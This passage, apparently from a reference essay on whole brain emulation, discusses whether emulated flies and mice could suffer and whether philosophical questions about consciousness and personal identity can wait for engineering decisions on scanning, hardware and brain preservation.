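On the 2008 success scale, the male fly map is close to a complete scan (level 1b) of a fly's nervous system. Shiu and colleagues' model goes part of the way to a brain database (level 2), because it includes a counterpart for each neuron in the scan but omits many of the neurons' properties. It does not reach level 3, which requires a substantial range of basic brain activity such as sleep or wakefulness, because its neurons are silent without stimulation. Eon's fly shows more behaviours, but the video is not evidence of a higher level until the company shows that the wiring produces them.

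An emulated fly would warrant more concern if its spontaneous activity resembled a living fly's, including a cycle of sleep and waking, or if it showed signs of weighing harm against its other needs. In experiments, for instance, a hermit crab that received an electric shock was more likely to leave its shell if the shell was a poor one. In Birch's review, this kind of trade-off counted as evidence of sentience, because a simple reflex would not depend on the shell's quality. Researchers could look for similar trade-offs in an emulated animal and check whether simulating a painkiller's effects changed them.

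If an emulated fly nursed an injured leg, this would be evidence of feeling only if the behaviour came from the reconstructed brain and not from later training. If the fly still nursed the leg after researchers had shuffled its connections, the training program would probably be responsible. If the behaviour disappeared, the case for concern would be stronger. A supporter of Seth's biological naturalism would still say the fly felt nothing, since it was not alive. But for anyone who thinks software might feel, this evidence would help to distinguish a model that deserves protection from one that only looks like a fly.

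### A hypothetical comparison with real mice

Suppose a company wants to test a drug in a procedure that causes an hour of pain. It can use 100 real mice, or it can run an imperfect mouse emulation 10,000 times, because runs are cheap. If real mice feel pain, using them causes 100 hours of it. The expected amount from the emulation is

10,000 × 1 hour × p × q,

where p is the probability that software can feel anything, and q is the probability that this emulation includes enough of a mouse to feel pain if software can. All the numbers here are invented, and the comparison assumes that the pain would be equally bad in both cases.

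| View | p | q | Expected hours of pain | With pain blocked in 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful about software | 2% | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Undecided | 20% | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Confident functionalist | 80% | 10% | 800 | 80 |

Someone who doubts that software can feel should prefer the emulation, while the other two should prefer the real mice. No experiment has measured p, and q depends on how much detail a mouse's pain requires, which nobody knows. The number of runs matters just as much. If the company ran the emulation a million times, even the doubtful person would expect 2,000 hours of pain. But if all the runs were exactly alike and Unification were true, together they would contain at most one hour of pain. The calculation also assumes that the virtual mice replace real ones, but the company might use both.

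The last column depends less on p. If the company can block pain in nine out of ten runs without spoiling the experiment, all three people should prefer the emulation to the real mice. This supports Sandberg's advice to use virtual painkillers even when nobody knows whether they are necessary. The painkillers work only if the engineers know which neurons to block, and in a faulty emulation the distress might come from somewhere else.

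## Whether the philosophy can wait for the engineering

The company testing its drug on mouse emulations has to decide whether to give them painkillers without knowing whether software can feel. The argument for doing the engineering first is unsound because it assumes that no important decision will depend on such questions before we understand them better. Its other premises are that engineers can build an emulation that does a job without settling what it is, that nobody can yet test for consciousness or personal identity, and that research on emulation will improve our understanding of both.

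### What favours waiting

Zanichelli and colleagues left ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey, as the 2007 workshop had done. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Someone who aligns images of brain slices has no special insight into whether a person survives being copied, and asking her to work on that question would slow down the imaging.

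Researchers can also study feasibility without settling the philosophy. Whether a microscope image reveals the strength of a synapse does not depend on whether Ann would survive as a program. If the brain turned out to have no scale separation, nobody could build an emulation, and most of the debate about what people would owe one would have no practical importance.

Better neuroscience would inform some of the philosophy. Shores thinks the success or failure of emulation would be evidence about whether the mind emerges from low-level brain activity, whether an emulation needs analogue hardware, and whether the randomness in neurons is too wild to reproduce. But engineers would judge an emulation by its behaviour, so they would count it as a success even if it behaved perfectly and felt nothing.

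Starting the discussion earlier may not bring agreement any sooner either. Thomas Reid published his story about the forgetful general in 1785, and philosophers were still divided about survival in the 2020 survey. This suggests that a few workshops are unlikely to settle the matter, but it also weakens the case for waiting, which depends on better answers arriving later. If neither argument nor neuroscience will produce agreement, the useful way to prepare is to work out how to make decisions without it.

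Nobody can yet test for consciousness or identity, but people often have to act on questions they cannot test. The case for deferral therefore depends mainly on whether the decisions can wait, and there are several reasons to think that some cannot.

### Deciding what to copy

The properties of a brain that an emulation has to reproduce depend on what the emulation is for. Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate this with software that emulates an old computer. The software can skip some of the old machine's steps and let the new processor do the arithmetic if only the result of a calculation is needed, but it may have to simulate the electronics in detail to reproduce an analogue video effect. They add that different parts of an emulation might use different levels of detail.

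Suppose emulating Ann's visual areas neuron by neuron is expensive, so engineers instead use image-recognition software that sends the rest of the emulated brain the same signals. The emulation still says the apple is red and reaches for it. The shortcut is harmless if seeing red is like the calculation. But if it is like the video effect, the emulation no longer sees anything, and no test of its behaviour will reveal the loss.

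Zanichelli and colleagues describe which biological details are essential as a "strictly empirical question". That is true only once someone has said what the details are essential for. Experiments can show how much of Ann's visual system an emulation needs to name colours, but whether naming colours is enough depends on what the emulation's makers want to preserve.

Sandberg and Bostrom are inconsistent about what capturing the brain at the right level of detail would achieve. When they introduce scale separation, they assume it would allow an emulation to meet "the higher criteria", which would include consciousness and identity. In their list of assumptions, it only has to allow an emulation to meet "one or more" of them. An emulation that could hold a job but felt nothing would satisfy the second version but not the first.

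Engineers could copy more detail than behaviour requires and simplify later, once philosophers know more. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to need extra detail anyway, because nobody will yet know what to leave out. Copying extra detail is sensible, but it takes more scanning and computing, so engineers must stop somewhere, and they cannot go back to a destroyed brain for something the microscope missed. A company looking for savings will also begin by cutting the details that make no difference to behaviour.

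Engineers could instead aim only for the right behaviour, for research or for work. That aim is coherent and needs no theory of consciousness. But they would then have no grounds for selling the emulation as a way to survive death, and they would still need to consider whether it could suffer.

### Choosing the hardware and the procedure

Sandberg and Bostrom discuss special hardware as a way to save time and money. They cite a programmable chip that ran a model of a motor neuron about ten times faster than software did, and a climate-modelling study in which custom processors cut costs by a factor of 24 to 34. If integrated information theory is right, the choice of hardware could also determine whether an emulation has any experience, so a company could spend twenty years fitting its models to ordinary processors and produce thousands of emulations that feel nothing.

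The best reply is that if philosophers later decide that only brain-like chips can support feeling, engineers can transfer the emulations to them, provided the models contain enough detail. Ben's emulation might run on an ordinary server for a year before the transfer. If the theory is right, the emulation would only then begin to feel things, and would remember a year that nobody had experienced. That would be strange, but the engineers would have corrected their mistake.

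They could not correct a mistake about the procedure in the same way, because nobody can reassemble a sliced brain and try gradual replacement instead. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, connects several procedures with the views of the self that lead people to demand them:

| What people think must continue | What they demand |
|---|---|
| The same physical molecules | Cryonics |
| Unbroken awareness | Gradual transfer |
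| An almost exact copy of the brain | A simulation at the level of molecules |
| The same quantum state | Quantum teleportation |

Hayworth thinks all four demands are unrealistic and come from the same mistake about the self. But if one of the views behind them is right, research on ordinary scanning could succeed completely and still not save anyone.

### Choices nobody can reverse

Hayworth recommends preserving a brain by embedding it in plastic. Pumps send glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels to lock the proteins in place, and then osmium tetroxide to fix the fats. Ethanol washes out the water, resin takes its place, and an oven at 60°C hardens the resin. The brain can then sit on a shelf for thousands of years until somebody slices and scans it.

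This suits a person who expects to survive as a program, but it is a bad choice for someone who thinks she will survive only if her own brain works again, because reviving the tissue would mean undoing every one of those steps. She would do better with a method that left some hope of revival, even if it recorded her memories less reliably. Anyone arranging preservation today already faces a decision that depends on what personal identity is.

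A supporter of deferral can reasonably say that people may choose how to be preserved after death, as they choose between burial and cremation, without waiting for philosophers to agree. Someone who picks the wrong method is no worse off than if she had been buried. This argument does not cover a destructive scan of a living patient, because the hospital would have to know whether to treat the scan as an operation or as assisted dying, and the patient's consent would not settle that.

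### Whether bad philosophy costs lives

Hayworth begins his essay with a man who has an aneurysm, a bulging blood vessel that is about to burst, deep in his brain. Surgeons offer to cool him to 10°C and stop his blood for an hour while they repair it. At that temperature, his neurons will stop communicating. He has read that the conscious self is a product of complex brain activity, concludes that he would never come back, and refuses. A week later the aneurysm kills him. His son, who hears the story as an adult, says that bad philosophy killed his father.

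The man is fictional, but the operation is real. Surgeons have used it since the late 1950s, and hundreds of patients have recovered. Hayworth thinks that people who reject brain preservation and uploading are making a similar mistake, and that their grandchildren will say the same about them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a "point of view" self, which is whatever she is conscious of at the moment, and a "memory" self, which is her store of memories, skills and habits.
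2. The point-of-view self contains little information, changes constantly and is much the same in everyone. Ken feeling happy is more like John feeling happy than like Ken feeling sad.
3. So what makes a person unique is the memory self.
4. A scan can copy the memory self, and the running emulation will produce a new point-of-view self from it.
5. So people who identify with their memory selves can survive uploading.

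For the second step, Hayworth relies partly on neurological patients. Some people lose the left half of their visual world after a stroke and do not notice. Clive Wearing lost his memories of events and cannot form new ones. He fills notebooks with statements that he has just become conscious for the first time, but he seems normal while playing the piano.

These cases show that people are aware of much less of themselves at any moment than they suppose, but not that a copy of Ken would be Ken. Someone can think that Ken survives only if his brain does without believing in any special feeling of being Ken. Wearing is also an awkward example for Hayworth, because he lost much of his memory self and hardly anyone would say that he had died. Hayworth could reply that Wearing kept his skills, which are also part of the memory self.

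The aneurysm patient was wrong about whether he would wake up, and later operations could have proved it to him. On uploading, however, Hayworth himself writes that science supplies only facts and each of us must decide what to regard as our true self. If he is right, a woman who cares about keeping her own brain has not made a factual mistake, and it is hard to see how her philosophy could be bad in the way the patient's was.

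The claim that such views have already caused deaths needs more support. Hayworth blames them for the lack of research money and for laws that forbid preservation before legal death, but his evidence about what scientists think comes from his own conversations. He also says that no hospital offers the procedure and that cryonics companies had not shown that their methods preserve a whole brain's circuits. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, a reply to a critical article by Michael Hendricks, he asks readers not to confuse what one such company sells with what is possible in principle. So if people have died unnecessarily, it is mostly because nobody developed a reliable service, and nobody could show until later, if ever, that such a service would have saved them.

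Mistaken optimism could kill people too. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Jeffrey Brown worries that people could give up their health, or control over their lives, to build a digital model that is not really them. Another student, Catherine Liang, warns of a process that only copies a person while the original dies.

Hayworth's imagined future in 2110 illustrates the danger. A woman walks into a hospital to be uploaded, though he doesn't mention any illness. Staff anaesthetise her, pump fixative through her body and slice her brain, and a robot wakes up with her memories. She has gained a better body if Hayworth is right that she survives this, but otherwise the hospital has killed a healthy woman, and the robot will still tell her family that the operation was a success.

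He expects that after a few such operations, people will find it silly to ask whether an uploaded person is the same person. They may well stop asking, but an emulation of someone who expected to survive would say she had survived, whether or not she had, so a fatal procedure could become as routine as laser eye surgery. Waiting until uploading is popular could make the question harder to think about clearly, because every family with an uploaded relative would have a reason to prefer one answer.

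A pessimist who wrongly refuses preservation loses a chance of life after her death, whereas an optimist who wrongly accepts a scan while healthy loses the decades she had left. This difference is a reason to allow preservation of the dead long before anyone scans the healthy, even if philosophers never agree.

### Before there is anyone to ask

Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones include emulating a roundworm, an insect or snail that can learn, a mouse or rat, and a larger mammal, all before the first human. They expect the emulation of the larger mammal to help researchers investigate safety concerns. If software can suffer, most of these experiments could do harm before any emulation can talk.

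*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) imagines a company that builds a human emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and adjusts her by trial and error. Her mind is barely coherent at first. Once she can think clearly, the company deceives her, erases her memory and alters her goals until they suit its purposes. It then tests copies of her for about 10 billion subjective years before releasing her without restrictions. Bradley and Saad do not offer this as a forecast, but it shows how much could happen to an emulation before its release, and why it could be a mistake to leave the philosophy until the product is finished. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems.

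Bradley and Saad also suggest discussing emulations early, while useful ones are still too far away for anyone to profit from ignoring their interests. That may change when companies invest, because a firm that expects to own Emma has a financial reason to hope that she feels nothing. Sandberg and Bostrom think a firm is unlikely to pursue emulation without a good prospect of owning what it develops.

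The most persuasive reply is that precautions do not require a theory of consciousness. Researchers can follow Sandberg's advice and treat an emulated mouse as if it might suffer, without waiting for philosophers to settle whether it does. This works well when the precaution is easy, as giving virtual painkillers may be, but when the only effective precaution is to cancel the experiment, researchers need some idea of how likely the suffering is. On this view, even if the metaphysics can wait, the ethical work must begin with animal emulations.

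### What to settle before speeding up

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that the decision whether to allow uploads can probably wait for decades or longer, but that people must already decide whether to speed up or slow down the neuroscience and imaging that would make them possible. Nobody knows how much time there is. According to the Foresight Institute, at the 2023 workshop Robert McIntyre discussed uploading a human brain within five years. The median guess in the later survey of neuroscientists was 2125.

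In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the risk of emulation causing a catastrophe probably depends on the order in which research advances. Broadly, they think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They are less sure about a second claim, that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start.

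Both suggestions are hard to combine with deferring the philosophy. Supporters of deferral expect a better understanding of the brain to improve the philosophy before anyone needs it. But if events followed the order that Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour, people might be talking to emulations before that understanding was complete. Hurrying could reduce the danger to human societies, but it could also leave less time to find out whether the emulations were suffering.

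Engineers could work on computer security beforehand without any theory of the mind. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could prevent others from stealing their computing time, but could destabilise international politics if such theft were easy. Security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods and code, because openness appears to make the technology safer if the computers running emulations are secure, but may make it more dangerous if they are hopelessly insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research.

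Secure computers would not remove every danger of openness, however, because a machine that keeps out thieves also prevents outsiders from seeing what its owner does. Anyone who downloaded an emulated mouse or person could run it at home and torment it in private, as programmers have already punished virtual flies in video games. Whether to publish the code therefore depends partly on whether the emulation could suffer.

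### Falsifiable design for philosophy

Nick Szabo's "falsifiable design", which includes a list of untested assumptions and experiments, offers a way to organise these decisions. Szabo adds, in a passage quoted by Sandberg and Bostrom, that nobody should base an important decision on a proposal without such a list. Sandberg and Bostrom list six main uncertainties, including whether scale separation exists, which animals to study first and when large investors will become interested. They do not list whether an emulation would be conscious, would be the person scanned or would have moral status.

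An essay in The New Atlantis also tries to state the premises of whole brain emulation and, if possible, judge them by falsifiable standards. The table below extends Szabo's idea to philosophical assumptions. This extension is original to this reference, not the work of Szabo or of Sandberg and Bostrom.

| Assumption | Engineering decision that rests on it | Does any experiment bear on it? | When must someone decide? |
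|---|---|---|---|
| A person can survive a complete pause in brain activity | Whether a scan may ignore the brain's activity and record only its structure | Yes. Patients recover after surgeons cool their brains and stop the activity | Before preserving or scanning anyone, though the surgery has largely settled it |
| Enough detail for behaviour is enough for experience | What to scan, and which shortcuts to allow in the model | Only in part. Experiments can find what behaviour needs | Before destroying a brain that nobody can scan again |
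| An ordinary computer can support experience | Whether to use conventional processors or brain-like chips | Indirectly, through studies of consciousness in people | Before promising anyone a conscious future, though engineers can move the program later |
| A person can survive as a copy | Whether to use scan-and-copy or gradual replacement | No. Experiments can show only how good the copy is | Before any destructive scan of a living person |
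| A person does not need her original brain to work again | Whether to preserve a brain for scanning or for revival | No, though experiments can compare what each method preserves | Now, for anyone arranging preservation |
| A partly accurate animal emulation cannot suffer | Whether to run test versions without pain relief | Only in part. Experiments can show how closely it resembles the animal | Before running a model that reproduces much of a sentient animal's brain |
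| A company may own an emulation | Who may copy, edit, pause or delete it | No. This is a moral and legal question | Before companies invest in the expectation of owning one |

Szabo's standard is too strict for some of these rows. No experiment bears on whether a person survives as a copy, so by that standard nobody could ever rely on a proposal to upload someone, however good the engineering. It would be more reasonable to ask designers to state untestable assumptions openly and, where they can, to avoid decisions that would be disastrous if those assumptions were false. For example, they could keep the raw images as well as the finished model, or leave some preserved brains unsliced.

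The philosophical questions can reasonably wait while engineers choose hardware, which they can change later, and during much of the basic research on microscopes and neural models. But people will have to act on the preservation of brains and the treatment of animal emulations before the philosophy improves, so deferral is not reasonable there. It also cannot justify scanning a living person first and asking afterwards whether he survived.

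A clinic could offer Ben a scan before philosophers agreed, but it would have to be honest about what nobody knows. It could tell him that experiments on other emulations suggest his would keep most of his memories. It should also tell him that the scan would destroy his brain, and that no experiment has shown that he would be the one who woke up.
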